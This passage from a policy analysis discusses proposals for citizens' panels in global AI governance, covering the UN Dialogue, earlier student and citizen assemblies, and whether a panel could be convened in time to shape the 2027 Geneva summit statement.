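The UN Dialogue has so far relied on consultations, with written submissions and a series of meetings before its first session. Davies and others used this process to propose a citizens' track, which would connect local discussions with international ones and report their results to governments. There is no sign yet that the UN has adopted it.

In 2024, Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* had already set out several options, including a global citizens' assembly. Charbonnier and Vergne, who organise citizen panels, describe a coalition with a similar aim that began at the Paris summit. Around the time of that summit, about 70 students drafted a roadmap for AI and democracy in an assembly described by ENS-PSL, one of the universities involved. Students are easy to recruit, but they hardly resemble the world's population. A global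 panel would need interpreters, travel money and a fair way to choose people from countries with very different populations.

The Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit have said more about the results they hope for than about public participation, and the plans reported so far do not include a citizens' panel. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* asks the hosts to let civil society and academics help set the agenda and make decisions, rather than only inviting them. This would help organised groups more than ordinary citizens, though those groups might then ask what had happened to the citizens' recommendations.

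Switzerland has plenty of experience consulting its citizens, who vote on national questions several times a year, but it has little time to convene a citizens' panel before the Geneva summit. EU officials saw the first draft of the Paris statement four weeks before that summit. On the same schedule, a draft for Geneva would circulate around 24 May 2027, so a panel would have to finish by early May to influence it. If the panel finished in April, governments could also discuss its recommendations at the UN Dialogue in New York in May.
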